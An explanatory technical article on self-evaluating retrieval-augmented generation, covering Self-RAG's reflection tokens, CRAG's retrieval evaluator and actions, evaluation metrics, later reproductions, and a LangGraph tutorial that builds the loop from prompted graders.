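# Self-Evaluating Retrieval Loops: Grading Passages and Answers, and When Another Pass Helps

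## What a self-evaluating retrieval loop does

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches text from a document collection or the web, and a language model uses that text to answer a question. This helps when the answer depends on material that was not in the model's training data, such as a company's own files or yesterday's news. A self-evaluating retrieval loop is a RAG system that also grades the text it fetches and the answer it writes. After a bad grade, it searches again or rewrites the answer.

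### RAG step by step

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their system shows its parts clearly. They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A passage is the unit that a system retrieves and, in a loop, grades. A neural network called an encoder then turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. These steps happen once, before any question arrives.

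A second encoder turns each incoming question into a list of the same length, and the search looks for the passages whose lists match it best. The retriever came from Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, who scored a question q against a passage p as

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

where E_Q and E_P are the two encoders and the dot means: multiply the two lists of 768 numbers entry by entry and add up the products. The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores, which is why the step goes by the name of top-k retrieval. Embeddings help when question and passage use different words. Asked "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", a keyword search has trouble finding a passage that calls Sauron a villain, while an embedding search can match the two words. On real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found an answer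 somewhere in the top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25, the standard keyword method. Keyword search won on a test set whose question writers had the passage in front of them and so reused its wording. Many systems now run both searches and merge the rankings, a combination that Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call a robust default.

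In the last step, the model generates an answer. Lewis and colleagues' system processed the question with one passage at a time and combined the resulting probabilities. The usual, simpler practice today is to put all k passages and the question into one prompt and have the model write the answer. Single-pass RAG is one retrieval followed by one answer, with no check or retry.

### Two ways to fail

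A single pass can fail because the needed passage never reaches the model. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, give the example of a user who wants to know whom the publisher of The North Star, an abolitionist newspaper, married. The answer depends on two facts: Frederick Douglass published the paper, and Helen Pitts Douglass was his wife. A question that needs several facts like this is called multi-hop, and the search for one fact often cannot start until another has been found. A system that searches for publisher and marriage together may settle on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches on Nell's marriage, even though the collection contains both of the right passages.

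Wei and colleagues measured how often an agent's wrong answers lacked a required passage, using 1,000 multi-hop questions from the MuSiQue test set. The agent, their baseline, could already search repeatedly and ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Between 66% and 69% of its wrong answers lacked at least one required passage, depending on the retriever. The share rose from 62% on two-hop questions to 81% on four-hop questions.

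The other failure comes after a successful search, when the passage is in the prompt but the answer departs from it. The model may add a detail that no passage contains, leave part of the question unanswered, or use knowledge from its training instead. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) divided medical questions into parts and found that models overrode the retrieved evidence with knowledge from training in 28.4% of them, while the evidence itself failed in only 7.0%.

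The most common type of failure seems to depend on the questions. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) examined 100 failing answers from an assistant for technical documentation and attributed only 19 to a missing passage. The rest contained unsupported additions, gaps, or misquoted commands and version numbers. These three studies classify errors differently, so their percentages are not exactly comparable. The type of failure still makes a large practical difference, because a new search does little if the model ignores good evidence, and a new answer from the same passages cannot supply a fact that none of them contains.

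### The loop and its three checks

A self-evaluating loop is meant to detect which of these things has happened and respond accordingly. It uses a grader, which is a model or a prompt to a model, to judge a passage or an answer, and that judgment determines the next step.

For the North Star question, the first search returns some passages about the newspaper, some about Nell and perhaps one about astronomy. A relevance grader compares each passage with the question and drops the irrelevant ones. If too few remain, the system rewrites the query, for instance to "publisher of The North Star newspaper", and searches again. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and a grounding grader checks whether the passages support every claim in it. A last grader checks whether the answer addresses the question. The sentence "Frederick Douglass published The North Star" would pass the grounding check but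 fail this one, because the question was about whom he married.

After a rejection, the system can retry by writing a new answer from the same passages or by running a new search. The loop ends when an answer passes or the system reaches its round limit. At the limit, it returns its best answer or abstains, meaning it declines to answer. Self-RAG (2023) trained the answering model to make these judgements, corrective RAG (CRAG, 2024) placed a separate evaluator after the retriever, and many later builders prompt a general-purpose model to do each job.

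Graders make two kinds of mistakes. If the grader accepts a bad passage or answer (a false acceptance), the loop stops too soon. If it rejects a good one (a false rejection), the system runs an unnecessary retry and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Relevance and sufficiency, grounding and correctness

A passage is relevant if it bears on the question, even if it does not contain the answer. A set of passages is sufficient if together they contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that context. For example, if the question is where Bob was born, a passage saying that his mother was born in New York is relevant but does not answer it. If other passages say that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children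 were born in New York, the set is sufficient, but a grader looking at the passages one at a time could not detect this.

Small gaps count too. A reader cannot tell from "Ali lives in Paris" which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If a second sentence mentions Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille, the reader can tell that the country is France.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows why it matters not to confuse the two properties. They gave their agent a running checklist of unanswered sub-questions and did not change the retriever. With one retriever, the number of wrong answers that lacked a required passage fell from 383 to 274, but the total number of wrong answers fell only from 577 to 572. (With the other retriever, accuracy rose more, from 44.9% to 50.2%.) More of the remaining errors were refusals, wrong answers given despite complete evidence,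 or answers given before the evidence was complete. Part of that shift is an artefact, because the checklist revealed premature answers that could not be seen in the baseline's records. Even so, an agent that finds more evidence still has to judge when it has enough.

Sufficient context does not guarantee a right answer, because the definition counts context as sufficient even if the answer it contains is wrong, so that a grader can apply the definition without knowing the truth. Models can also be right without sufficient context. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time from insufficient context, through remembered knowledge, inference or a lucky guess on a yes-or-no question. When those models did not know, they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. A loop that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would have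 lost many right answers along with the wrong ones.

Grounding and correctness are similarly distinct. An answer is grounded if the given passages support every claim in it, and correct if it is true or, in a test, matches the reference answer. An old yearbook that names Bonn as the seat of the German government would ground the answer "Bonn", which is now false. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the reverse, in which a model states that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says only that Berlin has the best night-life. The answer is true, but the cited document does not support it. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) also treats correct answers with unsupportive citations as a separate kind of error.

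Much of the literature calls grounding "faithfulness", but Wallat and colleagues reserve that word for the stricter case where the cited document actually caused the model to write the statement. A model can also answer from memory and then look for a document that agrees. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations lacked the causal link. A grader that compares an answer with a passage cannot detect the difference, because the text is identical in both cases.

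### The measures

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly, and it depends on how the answers are judged. The strictest rule, exact match, requires the answer to equal the reference, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation, so "Douglass" scores 0 against "Frederick Douglass". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. In this example, all of the answer's words are in the reference (precision 1) and half of the reference's words are in the answer (recall 0.5), so F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. For longer answers, researchers often have a second language model judge whether the meaning agrees with the reference.

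For retrieval, Hit@k is the share of questions for which at least one of the k passages is relevant. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also rewards ranking more relevant passages higher. It divides each passage's relevance grade by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for the best possible order, giving a score between 0 and 1. If only one passage is relevant, the score is 1/log₂ 2 = 1 when that passage ranks first and 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5 when it ranks third.

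Retrieval and answer scores can move in opposite directions, so a retrieval score cannot replace an answer score. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) raised k from 2 to 5 on 500 questions. Hit@k rose from 0.726 to 0.834, while exact match rose from 0.455 to 0.481 at k = 3 and then dropped to 0.367. The generator was a small, old model that could read only about 500 tokens, so truncation may explain some of the drop, and the figures are weak evidence about current models.

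*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures of grounding. Citation recall is 1 for a statement that cites at least one passage and is supported by its cited passages taken together, and 0 otherwise. Citation precision is 1 for a citation if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. A citation is irrelevant if its passage cannot support the statement alone and the other cited passages support the statement without it. If a statement cites passages 2, 4 and 5 but needs both 4 and 5, and not 2, for support, recall is 1 and precision is two thirds. Recall is averaged over statements and precision over citations.

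In an early form of self-checking from the same paper, Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall. Recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8, as expected when answers are selected for recall, and human raters also judged the citations to be better. Fluency scores rose too, but correctness barely changed, going from 40.4 to 40.2.

A loop's overhead is commonly measured in tokens and latency. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by them. Latency is the time a user waits for the answer.

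### From fixed pipelines to search agents

The 2020 design retrieved once, using the user's wording, and could not recover from a poor first search. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of the field, traces how later systems changed this. WebGPT (2021) let a language model issue search queries and gather evidence before answering. ReAct (2022) alternated written reasoning with actions such as a search, and IRCoT (2022) used each new reasoning step to decide what to look up next. FLARE (2023) retrieved again when the model's confidence in its next sentence was low. Self-RAG then had the model output both its decision to retrieve and its assessment of the results. More recent systems such as Search-R1 learn when to search by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good final answers.

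Tang and colleagues distinguish a pipeline from an agent by who decides the steps. A pipeline follows a sequence its designer set in advance, which may include loops. In an agent, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop while it works on a question. By that test, a set of graders that trigger fixed retries is still a pipeline, no matter how many times it loops.

Commercial products now use agents that decide when to search. *SearchArt* (2026) lists OpenAI Deep Research, Claude Research, Gemini Deep Research and Kimi-Researcher as prominent examples. OpenAI explains in its developer documentation that its reasoning models analyse search results and decide whether to keep searching, and it recommends the non-reasoning mode for quick lookups. Anthropic's documentation likewise describes Claude deciding when to search, which it can do several times within one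 request.

### The price of another pass

Whoever makes the decision, a retry costs compute every time and helps only sometimes. Mishra and colleagues write the goal of such a system as

maximize E[ R(y, y*) − λ · Σ C(a_t) ]

where R is the quality of the final answer y measured against an ideal answer y*, C(a_t) is the cost of step t in tokens, time or fees, and λ sets how much quality a unit of cost must buy. Every step adds to the sum. R changes only if the final answer does.

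The checks add model calls even when nothing fails. Suppose a system retrieves five passages, grades each in a separate call, writes one answer and grades that answer twice. That takes eight model calls, whereas single-pass RAG takes one, and a retry adds more.

Repeated searching can also lower quality. Tang and colleagues report figures from Adaptive-RAG, a 2024 system that sorts questions by difficulty. Answering took 0.35 seconds per question without retrieval, 3.08 seconds with one retrieval and 27.18 seconds with several rounds. On questions that needed only one retrieval, using several rounds took about nine times as long and lowered F1 by 3.7 points. Letting the model choose when to search does not remove the problem. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes some search agents that stop while useful evidence is still available and others that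 keep searching when none is left.

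## Self-RAG and corrective RAG as published

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds the grading into the model that writes the answer, while *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate grader. Both papers used Meta's open Llama 2 models and reported large gains over single-pass RAG. Later developers applied both names to loops that retry after a bad grade, although neither published system has such a loop.

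### Self-RAG's four kinds of reflection token

A language model writes by choosing one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. Asai and colleagues added four types of new tokens to that vocabulary, which they call reflection tokens. Each one stands for a verdict, such as "relevant" or "fully supported", and the model produces it the same way it produces a word.

| Type | What the model judges | Possible values |
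|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Would retrieved text help with what comes next? | yes, no, continue with the passage already in use |
| IsRel | Does this passage give useful information for the request? | relevant, irrelevant |
| IsSup | Does this passage support the sentence? | fully, partially, not at all (or it contradicts it) |
| IsUse | Is the response helpful and informative? | 5 (best) to 1 |

IsRel corresponds to relevance and IsSup to grounding. IsUse is deliberately scored without regard to truth, so a false answer that seems helpful can score a 5. No token covers sufficiency, because the model assesses one passage at a time.

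### Training the critic and the generator

Ordinary text contains no reflection tokens, so Asai and colleagues had to create training data. They first wrote an instruction with a few worked examples for each token type and had GPT-4, a leading model of the time, label a random sample of cases. This gave them about 12,600 labels for retrieval, 19,300 for relevance, 11,200 for support and 3,800 for usefulness. They then checked 20 labels of each type by hand. They agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of the retrieval and relevance labels (one disagreement in each set of 20), 90% of the support labels and 80% of the usefulness labels.

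Because labelling the whole training set with GPT-4 would have been expensive, the team trained a critic, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters (7B), to imitate GPT-4's labels. On examples held back from training, the critic matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval labels, 93.5% of support labels, 80.2% of relevance labels and 73.5% of usefulness labels. The paper's main text describes this as more than 90% agreement on most types, though only two of the four reach that level. In many of the usefulness errors, the critic confused a 4 with a 5, a distinction on which people also disagree.

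The critic then annotated 145,619 examples, which the paper rounds to 150,000. Each example was a request with an existing answer from one of eleven public datasets of instructions, dialogues and questions. If the critic judged that retrieval would help, the procedure split the answer into sentences and fetched passages for the sentences that needed evidence. The critic graded each passage for relevance and support. The procedure then inserted the highest-ranked passage that was relevant and at least partially supported the sentence, along with its grades. If no passage qualified, it inserted a random one with its poor grades.

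The answers stayed unchanged. In a training example about computer memory, one sentence is labeled "partially supported" but left as written. The model therefore learned to label weak sentences but had no examples of repairing them.

In the last step, the generator, a Llama 2 model with 7B or 13B parameters, learned to write this annotated text, verdicts included. Training maximized

E[ log p(y, r | x) ]

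where x is the request, y the answer and r the reflection tokens. The inserted passages were part of the text, but their words did not count in this objective, so the model learned to use passages without learning to write them. Once training is over, the system no longer needs the critic. Its grades are then imitations of a critic that was itself imitating GPT-4, and each stage can add errors.

### How Self-RAG writes an answer

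The trained model works in segments, which in the experiments were single sentences. For each one:

1. The system computes the model's probability of a "yes" on the Retrieve token, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the result exceeds a threshold, it searches, using the request and the sentence just written. The threshold was 0.2 for most tasks and 0 for the citation task, which in effect forces a search every time.
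2. The retriever returns several passages, five by default. The model processes each of them separately and in parallel. It grades the passage for relevance, writes a candidate sentence from it, and grades the candidate for support and usefulness.
3. The system scores the candidates and keeps the best two partial answers.
4. It extends both partial answers by another sentence in the same way, and at the end returns the complete answer with the best score.

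Carrying several partial answers forward like this is called beam search. If the model skips retrieval, it writes the next sentence and grades its usefulness.

The score of a candidate sentence y_t, written from passage d after the earlier sentences y_<t, is

f = p(y_t | x, d, y_<t) + w_rel · s_rel + w_sup · s_sup + w_use · s_use

The first term is the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. The other three use the probabilities of all the possible verdicts, so a hesitant "fully supported" counts for less than a confident one:

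s_rel = p(relevant)

s_sup = p(fully) + 0.5 · p(partially)

s_use = p(5) + 0.5 · p(4) − 0.5 · p(2) − p(1)

Within each type, the system first rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The default weights are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness.

Suppose two candidates both have a relevance score of 0.9 and a usefulness score of 0.8. Candidate A stays close to its passage. The model gives the sentence a probability of 0.5, and gives full, partial and no support probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so A's support score is 0.8 and its total is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.6. Candidate B reads more naturally, with a probability of 0.8, but it adds a detail that the passage lacks. Its support probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so its support score is 0.4 and its total is 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.5. A ranks higher, but if the user halves the weight on support, B ranks higher by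 2.3 to 2.2.

A user can change the weights without retraining the model, and can also impose a hard rule, such as dropping every candidate that the model marks as unsupported.

Because the same model writes and grades the answer, one misreading can cause errors in both. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, Self-RAG retrieved a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris. It answered "Sam Harris", then graded the passage relevant, the answer fully supported and the response a 5. In another example, the model correctly marked its own sentence as contradicted but left it in the output. It had written that Rory Tapner had been chief executive of the private bank Coutts since 2010, but the passage said that he stepped down in 2015. The mark would have warned a reader who saw it, and a hard rule could have removed the sentence.

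### What Self-RAG gained

Asai and colleagues tested Self-RAG on six tasks. For one, PopQA, they used 1,399 questions about obscure subjects whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 100 views a month. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer. The 7B version scored 54.9% and the 13B version 55.8%, against 50.8% for ChatGPT with retrieval and 38.2% for the plain 7B Llama 2 with retrieval.

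A more informative baseline was a 7B Llama 2 that the team trained on the same requests and answers, without passages or reflection tokens, and then gave retrieved passages during the test. It scored 48.7%, which is 6.2 points below Self-RAG, so the extra requests and answers alone cannot explain that gap.

The largest difference was in citations. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need long answers, the 7B Self-RAG scored 66.9 for citation precision and 67.8 for citation recall. The trained baseline scored 5.0 and 7.5, which is unsurprising because it had seen no passages in training. ChatGPT with retrieval scored 65.1 and 76.6. Self-RAG did not improve correctness on ASQA, however, scoring 30.0 against 31.0 for the trained baseline and 40.7 for ChatGPT.

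Self-RAG also stayed closer to its retrieved text than three other models did. On PopQA and TriviaQA, only 2% of its correct answers were missing from that text, compared with 15–20% for the others. This makes its answers easier to trace, and suggests that it seldom answers from memory when the search misses the answer. The larger models of 2024 often did so successfully in Joren and colleagues' tests.

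To see which parts mattered, the team trained variants on 50,000 examples. One was trained without passages, and another was always given one passage but no reflection tokens. Both performed much worse than the full system. The second comparison is more informative because that variant had also learned to answer from retrieved text. At inference, using only the top-ranked passage caused a large drop on PopQA and ASQA, and removing the support grade from the score hurt results on ASQA. These tests used only 150 ASQA questions.

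Raising the support weight increased citation precision on ASQA but reduced fluency, as measured by MAUVE, which compares a collection of machine-written texts with human-written ones. Longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the citations do not fully support, so a score that penalises weak support favours shorter and plainer sentences. Asai and colleagues give a similar reason for why the 7B model beat the 13B model on factual precision in biographies, by 81.2 to 80.2. They explain that the smaller model often wrote less and stayed closer to the evidence.

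A higher retrieval threshold means fewer searches, but how much accuracy falls depends on the questions. It fell slightly on PubHealth, a set of true-or-false health claims, and more on PopQA, where a model is less likely to have memorized the answer.

### CRAG's evaluator and three actions

Yan and colleagues focused on one failure, a search that returns the wrong passages, and wanted a fix that could be added to any RAG system. Their grader, which they call a retrieval evaluator, is a version of T5-large, an older language model with 0.77B parameters, about a ninth the size of Self-RAG's critic.

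The evaluator's training labels took little effort to produce. Each PopQA question comes with the title of the Wikipedia page about its subject, which the team used to find a passage to label 1. For negative examples, labelled −1, they sampled other retrieved passages that resembled the question but were not relevant. They trained the evaluator on the PopQA questions outside the test set. The labels are approximate, since a passage from the right page may not contain the fact in question, but the evaluator judged the retrieval results for the test questions with 84.3% accuracy.

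When a question arrives, the evaluator gives each retrieved passage, usually ten of them, a score between −1 and 1. Two thresholds then determine what CRAG does:

- **Correct.** At least one passage scores above the upper threshold. CRAG keeps the retrieved text and filters it.
- **Incorrect.** Every passage scores below the lower threshold. CRAG discards them all and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous.** In all other cases, CRAG combines the filtered passages with web results.

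These names describe the search results, not the answer. "Correct" means only that at least one passage looks relevant. If the question is who married the publisher of *The North Star*, a good passage about the newspaper could trigger the "Correct" action. CRAG would then answer without a web search, even if no retrieved passage mentioned the marriage.

The team added the Ambiguous action after early trials with only the other two actions, in which results depended too heavily on the evaluator being right. They set the thresholds for each task by experiment. On PopQA the upper threshold was 0.59 and the lower was −0.99, so CRAG discarded the retrieved passages only when every one scored close to the evaluator's minimum. The thresholds were 0.5 and −0.91 for PubHealth and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and 0.95 and −0.91 for biographies.

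CRAG filters each passage by splitting it into strips of a few sentences and scoring every strip with the same evaluator. A passage of one or two sentences stays whole. CRAG drops strips that score below −0.5, keeps at most five of the others, and joins them in order. A long passage with one useful paragraph thus shrinks to roughly that paragraph before it reaches the generator.

For a web search, ChatGPT reduces the question to at most three keywords or phrases, so "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?" becomes "Henry Feilden, occupation". CRAG sends these to Google, prioritizes Wikipedia pages, and uses the evaluator to select relevant paragraphs from the results. The generator then writes its answer from the remaining text.

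### Where CRAG's gains come from

Yan and colleagues tested CRAG with two generators, plain 7B Llama 2 and the 7B model that Asai and colleagues had trained for Self-RAG. On PopQA, CRAG raised accuracy over single-pass RAG from 50.5% to 54.9% with plain Llama 2, and from 52.8% to 59.8% with Self-RAG's model. The gains on the other three tasks ranged from 2.8 points, on biographies with plain Llama 2, to 36.6 points, on PubHealth with Self-RAG's model.

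That largest gain is hard to interpret. The single-pass baseline got 39.0% on true-or-false questions, worse than random guessing, so some of its errors may have been replies in the wrong form. The team found that plain Llama 2 often failed to answer "true" or "false" at all.

The CRAG paper also tests feeding CRAG's corrected text into the full Self-RAG procedure. This combination scored 61.8% on PopQA, against 54.9% for Self-RAG alone, and 86.2 on the biography task, against 81.2. On ARC-Challenge, the scores were nearly the same (67.2% against 67.3%).

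The PopQA experiments give the best view of which parts of CRAG do the work. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Version | Plain Llama 2 | Self-RAG's model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single-pass RAG | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Single-pass RAG with web results added | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| **Complete CRAG** | **54.9** | **59.8** |
| Without the Correct action | 53.2 | 58.3 |
| Without the Incorrect action | 54.4 | 59.5 |
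| Without the Ambiguous action | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Without filtering the retrieved passages | 49.8 | 54.2 |
| Without rewriting the question as keywords | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| Without selecting from the web text | 50.9 | 58.6 |
| Correct action for every question | 52.4 | 56.7 |
| Incorrect action for every question | 47.0 | 48.5 |
| Ambiguous action for every question | 52.7 | 58.0 |

Removing a single action lowers the score by only 0.3 to 1.7 points, partly because the remaining actions still handle the affected questions reasonably. Without the Incorrect action, for example, those questions go to Ambiguous, which also searches the web. A difference of 0.3 points is about four questions out of 1,399, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the smallest of these effects could be chance.

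Removing CRAG's filter lowers the score by 5.1 to 5.6 points. With plain Llama 2, CRAG without the filter does slightly worse than single-pass RAG. Filtering also helps without web search. Applying the Correct action to every question gains 1.9 points over single-pass RAG with plain Llama 2, a little under half of CRAG's total gain, and 3.9 points with Self-RAG's model, a little over half. Replacing the retrieved passages with web text for every question does worse than making no corrections.

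Because CRAG, unlike ordinary RAG, can search the web, Yan and colleagues tested whether web access explained its gains. Adding web results to single-pass RAG improved it by only 1.7 and 1.0 points with the two generators, leaving it 2.7 and 6.0 points behind CRAG. They attribute the remaining gap to self-correction, but that term covers both filtering and choosing between actions. The version that always takes the Ambiguous action helps separate the two, because it filters and uses both sources without having to choose. It trails full CRAG by 2.2 points with one generator and 1.8 with the other. Grading the search to decide what to do next, the part of CRAG most like a loop, therefore seems to be worth about two points on PopQA.

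CRAG's web search should matter more when the original retriever is poor. "Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation" simulates a poor retriever by deleting accurate retrieval results at random. In this test, CRAG combined with Self-RAG lost less accuracy than Self-RAG alone.

Yan and colleagues call CRAG's overhead modest. They measured 0.363 seconds per question for RAG, 0.512 for CRAG, 0.741 for Self-RAG and 0.908 for CRAG and Self-RAG combined. CRAG took 41% longer than RAG. These are rough estimates for the generation phase alone and leave out retrieval and data processing. When CRAG makes a correction by searching the web, the user also has to wait for the search and for the pages to load, so the timings understate the delay.

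### Neither system is a retry loop

CRAG comes closer to retrying. After it rejects the search results, it rewrites the question and searches the web, but at most once. The evaluator selects text from the web pages, but a poor set of pages does not trigger another search. No grader checks the answer either, so CRAG cannot detect an answer that departs from good evidence.

Self-RAG may search many times during a long answer, but it does so to write the next sentence, not to retry after a bad grade. If all five passages are poor, the model still keeps the highest-scoring candidate and moves on. This resembles Gao and colleagues' selection among four finished answers, except that Self-RAG selects after every sentence.

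Self-RAG's sentence-by-sentence searches can still help with multi-hop questions. If its answer begins with "Frederick Douglass published *The North Star*", the text for the next search contains his name and may bring up the passage about his wife. But if both surviving partial answers name William Cooper Nell, the text for the next search will contain the wrong name, and the model never writes a new query to recover from the mistake.

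Some later papers use the names for pipelines that differ from the published systems. *Replace, Don't Expand* (2025) uses "Self-RAG" for a prompted pipeline that rewrites the query after an unsupported answer, with a limit of three attempts. The "CRAG" baseline in Pu's *BELIEFRAG* (2026) rewrites the query and retrieves again from a shared collection. Scores for these pipelines and scores for the published systems are therefore not interchangeable.

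The two systems also differ in what they require to build. Self-RAG needs a generator whose weights the builder can change, an annotated training set, and a training run, for which Asai and colleagues used four Nvidia A100 processors. Switching to a newer model requires training again. When Yan and colleagues ran the Self-RAG procedure on plain Llama 2, which had not been trained to use reflection tokens, it scored 29.0% on PopQA, compared with 50.5% for single-pass RAG.

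CRAG can use any generator, including a commercial model available only through an API. It needs a small evaluator, training questions whose relevant pages are known, and suitable thresholds. Yan and colleagues call the need to train this evaluator the method's main limitation. They trained theirs on PopQA and reused it unchanged for biographies, health claims and science questions, so only the PopQA results show how it performs on the kind of question it was trained on.

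### Later comparisons under equal conditions

Results like these depend heavily on the strength of the baseline. Asai and colleagues reported 38.2% on PopQA for the 7B Llama 2 with retrieved passages. Yan and colleagues, who took their retrieval results from the Self-RAG project, got 50.5% from what appears to be the same model. Differences in set-up, such as the prompt, presumably account for the 12-point gap, which is larger than CRAG's PopQA gain with either generator.

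In *RAGLAB*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) controlled such details more strictly. They trained two copies of a Llama 3 model on Self-RAG's data, one with the reflection tokens and one without, and gave both the same retriever and copy of Wikipedia. They tested 500 questions from each of ten benchmarks. With the 8B model, single-pass RAG scored higher than Self-RAG with constant retrieval on seven of the ten. PopQA was almost a tie (38.8% against 38.0%), and Self-RAG had a clear lead only on ASQA, with a correctness score of 32.3 against 23.8.

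With the 70B model, the result reversed. Self-RAG led on eight benchmarks and tied on one, scoring 45.2% against 39.6% on PopQA and 46.0 against 27.6 on ASQA. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it significantly outperformed the other methods at this size. But its F1 on PopQA was 16.8, against 39.0 for single-pass RAG, and its F1 also trailed by a wide margin on the three other short-answer sets. F1 penalizes surplus words, so Self-RAG probably wrote much longer answers. Longer answers are also more likely to contain the reference, which may have inflated Self-RAG's accuracy.

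Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), in *InstructRAG*, retrained Self-RAG on the 8B Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model already trained to follow instructions, and searched extensively for the best settings. The retrained Self-RAG scored 55.8% on PopQA, the same as they list for the 7B Llama 2 version. Llama 3 Instruct scored 62.3% with the passages placed in its prompt and no further training. This single-pass RAG gave more correct answers than Self-RAG on four of five benchmarks and tied on the fifth. Self-RAG had better citation scores on ASQA, with precision and recall both at 69.7, against 62.1 and 66.4 for single-pass RAG.

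Ordinary training on each benchmark's own questions also beat Self-RAG on PopQA, scoring 61.0%, but that comparison is less even because Self-RAG could not be trained on those questions without GPT-4 labels for them. Wei, Chen and Meng suggest this as a reason for Self-RAG's weak results, but it cannot explain why Self-RAG lost to plain RAG, which had no extra training.

A test on database questions supports the same conclusion. *Revolutionizing Database Q&A with Large Language Models* (2024) compared several methods on the same 8B Llama 3 Instruct model and found that the methods that generate sentence by sentence, including Self-RAG, made the answers worse.

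These comparisons suggest that much of Self-RAG's original accuracy advantage came from Llama 2's weakness at using retrieved text. Its advantage in citations has held up better. Self-RAG was designed to tie each sentence to one passage, and a stronger general model does not necessarily do that as well.

Less evidence is available for CRAG. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wei, Chen and Meng included it. A small reproduction by Yalavarthi (2026), *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found a gain of 3.0 points on PopQA in a single run with a newer generator. The baseline used only the top-ranked passage, so the gain may partly come from using more text.

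## Building the loop from prompted graders

A developer can build a self-evaluating loop without training anything by writing a prompt for each check and sending it to a general-purpose model. A widely copied example is the Self-RAG tutorial for LangGraph, an open-source library for programs in which a model takes several steps. LangChain, which makes the library, presented the design in the post *Self-Reflective RAG with LangGraph* (Gola, 2024). Mistral AI's *Adaptive RAG with Langchain* is an adapted copy, and IBM and Elastic have published LangGraph tutorials that draw on the same group of papers.

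### The tutorial node by node

LangGraph represents a program as a graph. A node is a function that does some work, an edge determines which node runs next, and the state is the data that the nodes share. This tutorial's state has three fields: the question, the passages and the answer. A run goes as follows:

1. The retrieve node searches a small collection, three blog posts about language models cut into passages of up to 250 tokens. It returns four passages.
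2. A relevance grader gets the question and one passage at a time, and replies yes or no. Its prompt says "It does not need to be a stringent test" and counts a passage as relevant if it contains a related keyword or meaning. The node drops the passages that get a no. If none remain, the run skips to step 6.
3. The generate node writes one answer from all the remaining passages.
4. A grounding grader judges whether the passages support the answer. After a no, the run returns to step 3.
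5. An answer grader judges whether the answer resolves the question. After a yes, the run ends.
6. After a no, the rewrite node rephrases the question to suit an embedding search, and the run returns to step 1.

Every call uses GPT-3.5 Turbo, an inexpensive OpenAI model at the time, with temperature set to 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the model picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same or nearly the same output.

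The yes-or-no verdicts replace Self-RAG's reflection tokens but don't keep their probabilities, so a borderline yes counts as much as a confident one. Gola explains that the graph saves calls by writing one answer from all the relevant passages instead of one per passage. With prompted graders and four passages, Self-RAG's scheme would take 4 relevance grades, 4 answers and 8 checks, or 16 calls, while the graph needs 7. But if its answer is bad, the graph has no other candidates to choose from and has to try again.

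Gola's companion graph for CRAG departs further from the original method. It searches the web if any passage is irrelevant, whereas CRAG does so only when no passage scores well. Gola also leaves out CRAG's filter as inessential to understanding the workflow, although much of CRAG's gain came from it.

### What each grader receives

A grader can judge only what its prompt contains, and no grader in the tutorial gets the question, the passages and the answer together.

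| Grader | Question | Passages | Answer | What it has no way to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | yes | one at a time | no | whether the passages are sufficient together, or contradict each other |
| Grounding | no | all that were kept | yes | whether the supported claim is the one the user asked about |
| Answer | yes | none | yes | whether anything supports the answer |

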